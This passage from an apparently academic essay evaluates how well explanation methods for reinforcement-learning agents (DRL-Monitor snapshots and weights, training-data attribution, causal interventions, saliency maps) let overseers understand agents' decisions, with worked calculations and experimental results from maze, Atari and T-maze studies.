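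The best support for the second premise is Dao's replay experiment, in which agents that trained more often on tagged moments scored higher. The advantage appeared only after about 400,000 steps, which Dao attributes to the time the network needs to form a useful perception. The experiment compared the method with ordinary replay and with prioritised replay, which favours moments where the agent's value estimates were furthest off. But the monitor also leaves out near-duplicates, so the tagged moments are probably more varied than a random sample. A comparison with agents trained on an equally varied set chosen some other way would show whether these particular moments matter or only their variety.

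Another result from the thesis suggests that the second explanation is worth testing. In Breakout, where the agent bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Dao raised the picture mask's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 and got fewer snapshots, including some that weren't in the larger set. Dao explains that the discarded snapshots had similar counterparts in the new set, so the smaller set seems to cover similar experiences. It also means that overseers can infer little from a snapshot's absence about whether the experience mattered.

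The third premise concerns the three snapshots the overseer sees, which are those most similar to the current moment. The caption to the maze pictures describes the snapshots as being in order of "effect", but a snapshot's effect on the prediction also depends on its weight. A snapshot with a similarity of 0.95 and a weight of 2 contributes 1.9, while one with a similarity of 0.60 and a weight of 30 contributes 18. If three other snapshots are more similar to the current moment, the overseer does not see the one that contributes 18.

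What the snapshots show also depends on whether "similar" includes the action. For the maze, the paper says only that the kernel function selects the snapshots. If this means the full kernel, applied to the current picture and the action the agent is taking, a snapshot with an identical picture and the opposite action scores close to zero. The nearest snapshots will then nearly always show the agent's current action because the search selected for it. For Pong, the paper describes comparing only the pictures. Agreement between the snapshots and the agent would then be real evidence, but it is less certain to occur because, as Dao notes, slightly different states can have different actions.

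Even a snapshot identical to the current situation can show an action that departs from the agent's current rule, because the agent may have been exploring at the time or following a policy it later abandoned.

### From examples to a rule

Even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a snapshot is an example and comes with no statement of where it applies. For instance, the snapshot of the agent going right at B in the small maze fits the rules "go right at B", "go right anywhere in the top row except the end" and "go towards the green square". More snapshots from the same maze would eliminate some of these rules, but the maze agent's detour shows how easily the remaining ones can fail somewhere new.

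The monitor extends its examples to new moments using the similarity between perceptions. People can't see perceptions, so they compare the pictures by eye and may judge quite different things to be alike. Still pictures also leave out information that a player needs. In the Breakout snapshots that Dao discusses, a white arrow shows which way the ball is moving because the frame alone does not.

Two other methods partly address this problem by choosing moments when the agent's choice makes a large difference by its own estimate. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir 2018, described in Saulières) uses the agent's Q-values to choose important states and shows each with the moments before and after it. Huang and colleagues (2018) show states where the Q-value varies greatly between actions. DRL-Monitor instead chooses moments that help it predict Q-values, which may include ones where every action is about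 equally good.

A defender of snapshots could reply that this asks too much of them. Dao and colleagues wanted to follow an agent through training, and complained that earlier visualisations explained only the finished network. Dao and Lee compare the method to print statements, which programmers add to code to see what it is doing as it runs. The Pong snapshots serve this purpose well, because a programmer who sees that the agent at 1.5 million iterations catches only nearby balls has something specific to investigate. The authors' claim that the Ms. Pac-Man agent overvalues food is also a hypothesis to investigate.

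This is a good reply, and it requires much weaker premises. A hypothesis can be worth testing even if the monitor is inaccurate and the snapshots have no stated scope. Comparisons between stages still require some caution, because three pictures out of hundreds could change between fits even if the agent had learned nothing. Refitting the monitor several times at one stage would show how much the pictures vary when the agent stays the same.

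Snapshots show what the agent did in particular situations at a particular point in training, so they support claims about only some entries of the rule as behaviour. They don't state a rule as summary, though they can help a person think of one. They give only a hint of the rule as mechanism. If two snapshots with the goal in different places show almost the same perception, the network may be using little information about the goal, but someone would have to test that separately.

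### Predicting actions in new states

The claim would be stronger if people could predict the agent's actions in states that the snapshots don't include. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, using example states from two other agents. One agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and the other chose treatments in a simulation of HIV. The researchers recruited 147 people online, showed each 12 or 24 states with the agent's actions, and asked them to predict its actions in nine new states.

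The examples were chosen in two ways, one on the assumption that readers copy the agent's action from similar states, and the other on the assumption that readers work out the agent's goal and then plan as the agent would.

| Agent | Examples chosen for copying | Examples chosen for inferring the goal | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

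People did better than chance but were wrong more often than right. A computer program using the generalisation method that the examples were chosen for scored between 67% and 100% on the same test states, so the examples contained much more information than people extracted from them.

The participants' comments help to explain this. In the grid, one person concluded that the agent was always heading for a blue square. Another thought it was trying to reach the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by colour. Those who described working out a goal averaged 66%, compared with 27% for those who described copying. The groups were small (20 and 11 people) and participants chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. Still, it shows that participants supplied much of the "rule" themselves.

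The first version of this test for snapshots needs no human participants. Researchers could give the monitor new states, calculate its estimate for every action, and count how often the action it ranks highest is the one the agent takes. This would measure the monitor's fidelity in the sense used for decision trees, and would test the first premise much more directly than R² does. People could then make the same predictions from a fixed number of snapshots, while a comparison group made them from an equal number of randomly chosen moments.

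How much the result means would depend on which states the test used. On a 14-move route with seven moves right and seven down, someone who always answers "right" scores 50%. On familiar routes, people may score highly just by copying the nearest picture. Lage and colleagues left out grid states where several actions were equally good, and a test of snapshots should do the same, or it would penalise people for failing to predict arbitrary choices. It should also include many unfamiliar starting places, since that is where the maze agent stopped taking the shortest path.

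## Why a weight that tracks a Q-value does not explain a decision

DRL-Monitor gives every stored snapshot a weight, and its creators attribute a lot of meaning to that weight. Dao and colleagues describe the weights as measuring "how strong a snapshot affects the environment or policy development". Dao and Lee write that a weight "tells how good or bad a transition experience is".

The maze results offer some support for this. After training, Dao and colleagues plotted the agent's highest Q-value at each position and marked some of the active snapshots with their weights. Both the Q-values and the weights were high along the path to the goal. The weights were low on the right-hand side of the maze, which Dao and colleagues attribute to a lack of exploration, because training always started in the top left corner.

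The plot is the paper's only evidence for the link, and the paper reports no correlation coefficient. Each weight belongs to one particular action, while the plot shows the Q-value of the best action, so the two are comparable only where the snapshot shows the best action. Exploration may also have affected the weights. Low weights in a rarely visited area could reflect low Q-values there, or the monitor may have had too few moments from that area to pull the weights away from zero. Training another agent from random starting squares would help settle this. If the weights on the right stayed low, too little exploration was probably not the reason.

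### Why the weights follow the Q-values

The monitor's formula produces much of the link by itself. A snapshot's similarity to itself is 1, so the monitor's prediction for snapshot i is

Q̂ᵢ = wᵢ + Σ kᵢⱼwⱼ,

where wᵢ is the snapshot's own weight, and the sum runs over every other snapshot j, with similarity kᵢⱼ to snapshot i. If the snapshots barely overlap, the sum is close to zero and the prediction is nearly equal to the weight. The fitting procedure pushes the prediction towards the agent's Q-value, so the weight ends up near the Q-value too. In the small maze, for example, going down at C had a Q-value of 30.00 and a weight of 26.8.

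This would happen with any agent, good or bad, even if somebody replaced the Q-values with random numbers before fitting the monitor.

### How a good action gets a negative weight

The link can break when snapshots do overlap. Take two snapshots with Q-values Q₁ and Q₂ and similarity k. The weights that reproduce both Q-values exactly are

w₁ = (Q₁ − kQ₂)/(1 − k²) and w₂ = (Q₂ − kQ₁)/(1 − k²).

With Q-values of 10 and 8, the weights depend heavily on the similarity:

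| Similarity | Weight of the snapshot with Q-value 10 | Weight of the snapshot with Q-value 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 14.7 | −5.3 |
| 0.95 | 24.6 | −15.4 |

At a similarity of 0.9, a weight of 10 on the first snapshot would by itself predict a value of 9 for the second, which is too high. The second snapshot therefore gets a negative weight to bring its prediction down to 8, and the first gets a larger weight to compensate. The second weight is negative whenever the similarity exceeds Q₂/Q₁, which is 0.8 here. The storage wouldn't merge this pair, because their similarity is below the merging threshold of 0.99.

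Whether the sparse Bayesian test keeps both snapshots depends on the noise. Dao and colleagues start with a noise variance of one tenth of the variance of the Q-values, which is 0.1 here. With the first snapshot already in the model, the second has a sparsity factor s of about 0.21 and a squared quality factor q² of about 0.89, so the test keeps it. After the algorithm adjusts both α values, the weights are about 13.3 and −3.9. Both are closer to zero than in the exact fit, but the second is still negative.

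The second snapshot would fail the test if the noise variance were above about 0.26. If the algorithm re-estimated the noise from these two moments with only the first snapshot in the model, it would get about 0.55, and the second snapshot would fail. Real batches are larger, though. If the batch contained each moment twice, the new noise estimate would be about 0.37, the limit would rise to about 0.52, and the second snapshot would pass. In the earlier example of moments X and Y, which also had a similarity of 0.9, the test rejected Y at an assumed noise variance of 1.

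Dao and colleagues draw negative weights as red arrows and positive ones as green. An overseer would see a red arrow on the second snapshot and read in Dao and Lee's caption that red means negative behaviour. But the agent's expected total from that action is 8, and the action may well be the best available.

Now suppose all the agent's Q-values were 20 higher. The two snapshots would have Q-values of 30 and 28, and the exact weights would be 25.3 and 5.3. The second arrow would change from red to green, even though the agent would make the same decisions.

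In the maze, Dao and colleagues saw negative weights early and midway through training, but only positive weights remained active at the end. They suggest that most of the moments in the replay buffer were positive by then. A general rise in the Q-values could also leave only positive weights active.

Even a weight that matched its Q-value perfectly would leave out the other half of the decision, which is the value of the alternatives.

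### The same problem in the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about whether neurons encode action values. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, and each action's chance of reward changes every few dozen trials. Researchers fit a Q-learning model to the animal's choices to estimate how it values each action, then look for neurons whose firing rate tracks one of those values. Several groups reported finding many such neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

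In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) applied the standard analysis to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when only about 10% should have been classified that way by chance. The rate was also 42% for simulated neurons that did encode an action value. The analysis assumes that trials are independent, but both the firing rate and the estimated value change slowly. When the two drift in the same direction over many trials, the analysis counts each trial as separate evidence that they are related, and running more trials doesn't solve the problem. The analysis also classified real neurons from unrelated experiments as action-value neurons, including 36% of those from a monkey's motor cortex.

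As a remedy, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested whether each neuron matched the values from its own session better than those from other sessions. When they applied this test to earlier recordings from rats, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The test could still detect some neurons that encoded a value, since it identified 29% of them in a simulation.

For their second objection, they simulated an animal that learned which of two actions to prefer without calculating a value for either, and gave it neurons that encoded its probability of choosing an action. The standard analysis classified 38% of these as action-value neurons, because the probability of choosing an action rises with its estimated value.

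Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) by reanalyzing their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They compared the neurons with other sessions, simulated sessions and two kinds of artificial neural data that preserved the slow drift. In the last three tests, action-value signals were above chance in every rat brain area examined except one part of the striatum. When they compared the neurons with other sessions, they found fewer signals, but still more than chance in several areas. They argue that this comparison may be too strict for their data, because their sessions followed similar schedules and so produced similar values.

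This answers the drift objection well, at least for these recordings. It is less decisive about what the neurons encode, because many of them also followed the sum of the two values or the difference between them, and the difference is closely related to the probability of choice. Both papers analyse correlations, so neither shows that the signals affect the animal's choices.

The maze plot has a similar weakness. Neighbouring squares on one path have similar Q-values and probably similar weights, so ten snapshots along the path provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Researchers could adapt the session test by comparing the weights with the Q-values of other agents, trained with the goal in different places. With the goal in the same place, the agents would have nearly the same Q-values and the test would be too strict, as Shin and colleagues warn. But a good result could establish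 only that the monitor had learned this particular agent's values, which the quality filter already checks more directly.

### What a snapshot could be a cause of

An overseer who sees a high weight and says that the snapshot caused the agent's decision could mean any of three things, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The stored snapshot causes the agent's present action | Delete the storage, show the agent the same picture and see whether its action changes |
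| The original experience shaped the policy during training | Retrain the agent without the experience and compare the policies |
| Something in the picture drives the action | Change only that part of the picture and run the same network again |

Deleting the storage would not change the agent's decision, because the agent never consults the monitor. This holds even in versions of the method that use snapshots in training, because the snapshots affect the agent only through later changes to its parameters.

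A snapshot's weight does not establish the claim about training, although that claim is more plausible because the agent may well have learned from the experience that the monitor stored. The monitor calculates the weight from the network's Q-values at the time of the fit, whatever experiences produced them, so an experience could have a large weight even if the agent never drew it from the replay buffer.

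Two training runs on the same task can produce different policies by chance, so researchers who use retraining to test the effect of an experience would need several agents trained with it and several without it. The buffer may also hold ten nearly identical moments of an agent bumping into a wall. Removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all ten would leave the agent bumping into walls, so the experiment should remove groups of similar experiences as well as single ones.

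### Replaying the tagged moments

Dao and Lee came closest to testing the claim about training in *Relevant Experiences in Replay Buffer*. They ran the replay experiments on 11 Atari games that Dao's thesis later included, and the average gain over ordinary replay was 47%. The monitor examined the latest 256 steps at a time.

The tag records only whether a moment stayed in the monitor's model, not its weight. Snapshots with weights of 14.7 and −5.3 would both get the tag, and the agent would be equally likely to replay either. The experiment is therefore evidence about how the monitor selects moments, but it doesn't support any interpretation of the weights.

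The 47% is also hard to interpret. For each game, Dao and Lee calculated

(score with tagged replay − human score) / (score with ordinary replay − human score).

If a human scores 10, ordinary replay 11 and tagged replay 12, the formula gives 2, or a 100% improvement for one extra point. If both agents play worse than the human, the formula as printed gives the better agent a ratio below 1. The repeated runs on Boxing and Enduro are more convincing, because the methods differed by a statistically significant amount in both games (p = 0.00008 and p = 0.0012). In Pong and Freeway, agents already reached the best possible result with ordinary replay, so there was little room for improvement.

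The experiment also changes the replay frequency of many moments at once and measures only the final score, so it can't link a particular moment to a particular decision.

### Tracing a decision back to training data

Researchers in training-data attribution try to make that connection. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) were the first to do so for agents that collect their own data as they learn. A "snapshot" here is a copy of the policy at one point in training.

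Their agents learn by proximal policy optimisation, which works in rounds. In each round the agent collects a batch of records with its current policy and then trains on them. Hu and colleagues give each record a score for its influence on some target, such as the probability of braking in a certain situation:

score = Σ ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, z),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, z is the record, f is the target, and L is the quantity that training on the record tries to increase. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity rises as each parameter increases. The sum runs over every update in the round that used the record.

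Suppose a network has two parameters and the gradient of the target is (2, 1). A record that pushes the parameters in the direction (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so training on it made the action more likely. A record that pushes them in the direction (−1, 1) scores −1, so training on it made the action less likely. A snapshot weight involves no such calculation, because the monitor does not use data on how the agent's parameters changed.

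In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues traced how an agent learned to slow down when close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were ones where slowing down had turned out well or another action had turned out badly, regardless of the traffic. Later, they came from situations that resembled tailing a car. Towards the end, most influence scores were close to zero and noise dominated them. An overseer who wants to know where a finished agent's habit came from would therefore have to look at earlier training rounds, which is possible only if somebody saved them.

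Hu and colleagues also tested their scores by removing records, this time with the agent's total reward as the target. They removed records with negative scores, retrained from the same starting policy, and found that the agent usually did better. When they repeated this throughout training, agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Removing a similar share of records at random made agents do worse than ordinary training, which rules out the explanation that training on less data was enough to help.

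In the worst records, the training algorithm had often misjudged how good the action was, for example by treating a bad move as better than average. This gives a programmer a specific error to fix.

However, the authors acknowledge that their method "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation". A score covers only one round, but a record that changes the policy also changes what the agent does next, and so what it learns from later. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to include these later effects. They define a record's influence as

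f(θ without z) − f(θ),

where θ is now the parameters at the end of training, and "θ without z" means the parameters that would result from removing one use of the record and letting the rest of training proceed, including the collection of new data. In a simulated Moon landing, some records that looked harmful within their own round turned out to be beneficial over several rounds.

Retraining for every record would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues estimated the result mathematically. They checked the estimates by removing groups of records and retraining over two rounds. The table shows how well each method ranked the groups by their effect, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

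| Method | Ant (simulated four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah (simulated two-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gradient method that ignores later effects | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Liu and colleagues' full method | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The new method is better, but its rankings are still poor, and two rounds is a small part of most training runs. Yet when Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of these scores to choose which records to discard, agents needed 42.8% less data on average to match ordinary training. So attribution scores can be useful for training even if they are a poor guide to what each record did. The same may be true of the monitor's tags.

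### The Ms. Pac-Man diagnosis

Dao and colleagues' most ambitious use of snapshots was to explain why an agent failed. They based their diagnosis on three snapshots from a Ms. Pac-Man storage that grew to 993, choosing those with the largest weights at 2.4 million iterations. One had a negative weight, which they interpret as the agent avoiding a ghost. The other two had positive weights and showed Ms. Pac-Man heading for food with a ghost nearby. They conclude that the agent gives too much importance to food, and call this "the key reason" that Double DQN does not reach human level in the game.

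Dao and Lee later describe this as a bias "that needs to be fixed", and Dao's thesis repeats the diagnosis almost unchanged. The diagnosis may be right, but Dao and colleagues did not intervene to test it.

The signs of the weights provide little support, because a negative weight doesn't have to mean that the agent considers an action bad, as the example with Q-values of 10 and 8 showed. In the paper's rules for Ms. Pac-Man, the player earns 10 points for eating a dot and loses a life, but no points, when caught by a ghost. If those were the only rewards, no action could have a negative true value, and a negative weight would have to come from overlap between snapshots or from an error in the agent's estimates. The paper does mention negative rewards in the replay buffer, so there may have been a penalty that it doesn't list.

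The two pictures also don't establish that the agent was making a mistake. They don't show whether the ghost was approaching, and if the agent could eat the food and escape, going for it was sensible. Saying that an agent overvalues food should mean that it expects more reward from going for food than it actually gets. Researchers could check this by letting the agent play on from many such moments and comparing the rewards it collects with its Q-values, as van Hasselt and colleagues did for whole games.

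Even if the Q-values did turn out to be too high, the food might not be the reason. The network might respond too strongly to food, or it might hardly respond to ghosts, and either fault would send Ms. Pac-Man towards the same dot. A programmer would need to know which fault the network had before trying to fix it. Removing the food or the ghost from the picture and running the network again would help to tell them apart.

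Calling this fault the key reason for the agent's poor scores is a larger claim that requires evidence from training. Dao and colleagues suggest that the replay buffer may have contained too few negative experiences compared with positive ones. The later replay experiments improved the Ms. Pac-Man score by changing which moments the agent trained on. But they didn't specifically add encounters with ghosts, so the improvement could have come from something else.

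In the same experiments, Dao and Lee gave agents a reward of −1 instead of 0 for losing a life. This is close to a test of the diagnosis, but they applied the penalty to every agent, whichever replay method it used, so their results don't show how much difference it made. Training one group of agents with the penalty and another without it would show whether the penalty closes the gap with human players. If agents learned to avoid ghosts but still scored far below humans, overvalued food was not the key reason for the gap.

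## Testing a causal account by changing the agent's situation

Erasing a ghost from a Ms. Pac-Man screen and running the network again is an intervention, while recordings of ordinary play provide only observations. Causality researchers have a notation that distinguishes these two kinds of evidence.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A structural causal model is a set of equations that calculate each variable from its direct causes and random noise. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses such models to define three levels of causal question, which the small maze with a time bar can illustrate. On the usual run, the agent visits D, A, B and C once each, and the bar is nearly empty only at C. Suppose one network ignores the bar and another responds only to the bar, going down only when it is nearly empty. Let X be the state of the bar and Y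 the agent's action.

Association describes what occurs together. P(Y = down | X = low) is the proportion of the time that the agent goes down when the bar is nearly empty. It is 1 for both networks, so overseers can't use recordings of the usual run to tell them apart.

An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value. P(Y = down | do(X = low)) is the probability that the agent goes down when someone paints the bar nearly empty, whichever square the agent is on. Averaged over the four squares, this probability is still 1 for the network that responds to the bar, but 0.25 for the other network, which goes down only at C.

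A counterfactual is about a single past event. Suppose the agent at C went down when the bar was nearly empty. P(Y_full = down | X = low, Y = down) is the probability that it would have gone down at that moment if the bar had been full. This probability is 1 for the network that doesn't use the bar and 0 for the one that does.

Deng and colleagues point out that counterfactual data are generally impossible to collect because nobody can change the past. Simulated games are an exception. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that can rewind a run, keep the same random seed and change one thing. Without a simulator, the analyst has to rely on knowledge of similar agents. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a red pill when one gate is open, and the calculated probability that it would have taken red with the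 other gate open instead is 0.992. This figure depends on the assumption that every agent prefers either red or green.

### An agent that follows the floor

In their main example of confounding, Déletang and colleagues put agents in a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor and a reward pill at the left or right end. Agent A had trained only in mazes where each floor type always came with the same pill position, while agent B had trained with all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes with the pairings agent A had seen, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left.

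The researchers then switched the pill to the other end in a random half of the runs, without changing the floor. In other runs they changed the floor instead.

| Measurement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when researchers put the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when researchers put the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
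| Goes left when researchers make the floor grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Goes right when researchers make the floor sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Let T be the end the agent chooses, R the pill's position, F the floor and l left. The first row of the table comes from

P(T = l | R = l) = Σ P(T = l | F = f, R = l) × P(F = f | R = l),

where the sum runs over the two floors. The second row comes from the adjustment formula,

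P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ P(T = l | F = f, R = l) × P(F = f).

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the floors. In the matched mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor. The results for agent A suggest that this was grass, although the paper's description says sand. Grass therefore gets all the weight in the first formula, which gives 0.996. When the pill is moved at random, its position no longer depends on the floor, so each floor gets about half the weight in the second formula. Agent A goes right on sand with probability 0.987, which leaves 0.013 for going left. Equal weights give 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.013, or about 0.505. The reported 0.536 fits if about 53% of the sampled mazes had grass.

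The last two rows of the table show that agent A's choice is almost completely predictable from the floor. An overseer who saw only the 0.536 might wrongly think that the agent was choosing at random.

We can't use the adjustment formula to get this answer from recordings of the matched mazes, because the formula requires the probability of going left on sand with the pill on the left. Sand and a pill on the left never occur together unless someone sets up a maze that way.

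Agent B may never have gone to the wrong end, even though the estimate is 0.996 rather than 1. Déletang and colleagues began each estimate by assuming that all outcomes were equally likely, then updated it with data from 1,000 runs. If each of the four combinations came up about 250 times, a perfect record would give 251/252, or 0.996.

Another experiment tested how agents remember. A patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the far end, and the agent could see only one square around itself. One agent's network had an internal memory and the other's did not, yet both usually reached the correct end. The agent without a memory kept track of the cue by walking along the wall on the side where it would need to turn. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall, the one with a memory still succeeded with probability 0.996. The success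 probability of the one without a memory fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other.

Déletang and colleagues also traced a causal pathway in a task where the reward was behind a door and the agent needed a key if the door was closed. One agent had trained with both open and closed doors, and the other only with closed ones. When the researchers closed the door, each agent picked up the key with probability 0.998. When they opened it, the probability fell to 0.513 for the first agent but stayed at 0.996 for the second, so only the first agent's chance of picking up the key depended on the door.

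To measure how much the door affects the reward through the key, the researchers multiplied the effects along the path:

f(door) = Σ P(reward | do(key)) × P(key | do(door)),

where the sum covers having the key and not having it. For the first agent, this gives 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978 with the door closed, and 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744 with it open. The difference is 0.234, compared with 0.001 for the second agent.

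With the door open, the first agent collected the reward with probability 0.995, so the 0.234 doesn't mean that opening the door made it miss almost a quarter of its rewards. The 0.497 for going without a key is an average over open and closed doors, and an agent doesn't need a key when the door is open. The 0.234 is therefore evidence that the pathway exists, but a poor measure of how much the pathway matters.

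### What a saliency map measures

In all these experiments, someone had to suspect the right variable before they could test it. Déletang and colleagues admit that the floor was easy to spot and that the right variable won't always be. Saliency maps seem to avoid this problem because they test each part of the picture in turn and colour the parts that affect the network most.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, do this by blurring. They replace the current frame I with

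I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where A is a blurred copy of the frame and M is a mask that is strongest at one point and fades with distance. The saliency of that point is

S = ½‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²,

where z is the list of scores that the network converts into probabilities of actions. Suppose blurring the ball changes the scores of three actions from (2, 1, 0.5) to (1.2, 1.4, 0.5). The saliency is ½ × (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.40, and the agent's preferred action has changed from the first to the second.

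A higher saliency doesn't always mean a larger effect on the action. If blurring another spot raised all three scores by 1, its saliency would be 1.5, but the probabilities of the actions would stay the same. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares methods that blur or cover part of the picture and measure how the agent's Q-values change. A method that looks at one action's Q-value has the same weakness.

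The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which the researchers planted the cause. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of pixels to the top of each frame to show an expert agent's most likely move. They trained some agents to imitate the expert with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place. All the agents played at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them. The saliency maps differed clearly and showed that the first group was responding to the hints. This is a fairly easy test, because the hints were in a fixed place and blurring them removed the information directly.

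Greydanus and colleagues also examined Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly. Saliency maps suggested that several partially trained agents were not tracking the ghosts at all, and the researchers then noticed that being caught earned a reward of zero instead of a penalty. Dao and colleagues had blamed their own agent's failures on overvalued food. The two teams studied different kinds of agent, so both could be right, but the saliency result shows that neglect of ghosts is a serious alternative explanation for the failures of Dao and colleagues' agent.

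### Tests of claims based on saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental support. Annasamy and Sycara made one of the three. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

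Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They tested three claims of this kind with Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state directly.

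The first claim was about Breakout, where strong agents often open a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind the wall. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and mirrored the whole arrangement, including the ball and paddle. The saliency became weaker when they shifted the tunnel left and stronger when they shifted it right, so it depended on the tunnel's position. They present this result in pictures and graphs, without a summary statistic.

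The experiment makes the map weaker evidence that the agent aims, but it doesn't show that the agent fails to aim. To find out whether it does, the researchers would need to count how often the agent hits the ball towards the moved tunnel. Greydanus and colleagues also described a "tunneling mode" in Breakout, but their agent had a different network, one with memory, so this experiment doesn't test their claim directly.

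The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent might use the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. These changes affected the agent's rewards by different amounts, often because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern as before.

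| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between change in reward and change in saliency | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Resets to zero | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Random numbers | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed value | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Counts down | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

These figures are for object saliency, which measures the effect of masking whole objects. The paper's main text describes all but one of the correlations as insignificant, but its appendix shows that three of the four are significant. The correlations are still weak, since even one of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The p-values probably also overstate the evidence, because neighbouring moments of a game are not independent. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found the same problem with neurons. The correlations may also be partly due to how the researchers treated early deaths. After a death, they set saliency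 to zero and held the reward at its last value, which moves both away from their normal course.

The saliency map arguably showed correctly that the displayed score affected how the agent played, which a person might have dismissed. It didn't show what the agent used the score for, or which changes to the score would harm the agent's play most.

For the third claim, Atrey and colleagues had noticed that enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. This would fit an agent that had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers first measured the relationship over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved the enemies closer or farther away themselves. With object saliency, they found little connection either way. The results with blurring were more interesting:

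| Enemy | Correlation between distance and saliency in normal play | Correlation when researchers moved the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

A negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient. In normal play, the correlations for all five enemies are negative and highly significant, although the paper's text reports no correlation for this method. When the researchers moved the enemies, only the correlation for the first enemy remained significant (p = 0.01). Something else that changes during play probably produced most of the link between distance and salience. The samples for the other four enemies were smaller, so the experiment could have missed a weak effect.

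The experiment tested what affects saliency, not what affects the agent's moves. A more direct test of avoidance would be to put an enemy in the agent's path and record whether the agent turns away.

### Why blurring can test the wrong variable

Blurring intervenes on the pixels, but most of the claims are about tunnels, enemies and other parts of the game. The game draws each picture from its current state, and the network turns the picture into an action. When a researcher blurs the ball in the picture, the ball stays where it is in the game. In the notation of causal models, the map measures the effect of do(pixels), but testing those claims requires the effect of do(game state). Blurring is reasonable for testing a claim about pixels, such as the claim that the network responds to the planted hints.

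The game could also never produce the blurred picture, as Atrey and colleagues argue. The network never trained on half-blurred balls, so its response to one may reveal little about how it would respond to a ball in a different place.

Blurring is especially bad at detecting when something's absence matters. A black corridor looks almost the same after blurring, so it will have almost no saliency, even if the agent chose it because it contained no ghosts. Adding a ghost to the corridor would reveal this dependence.

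Memory causes another problem. Greydanus and colleagues observed that their Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had adapted too closely to one opponent. But their method blurs only the current frame, and the agent's network had a memory that could have retained the ball's position from earlier frames. In that case, blurring the current frame would make little difference. Changing the ball's course in mid-flight or giving the agent a new opponent would test their conclusion better.

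### How far an experimental result extends

Changing the game itself is better, but the result still applies only to the variable the researchers changed and the situations in which they changed it. Déletang and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent trained to collect rewards in the southern part of a room. It succeeded with probability 0.986 there, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. If they had moved the reward only within the southern part, they would have found that the agent followed it, and an overseer might have wrongly assumed that it would do so anywhere.

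An experiment can also miss a variable that matters only when another is absent. A T-maze agent might, for example, follow the pill when it is visible and the floor when an obstacle hides the pill. This agent would pass every test that agent B passed, because the pill was visible in all of them.

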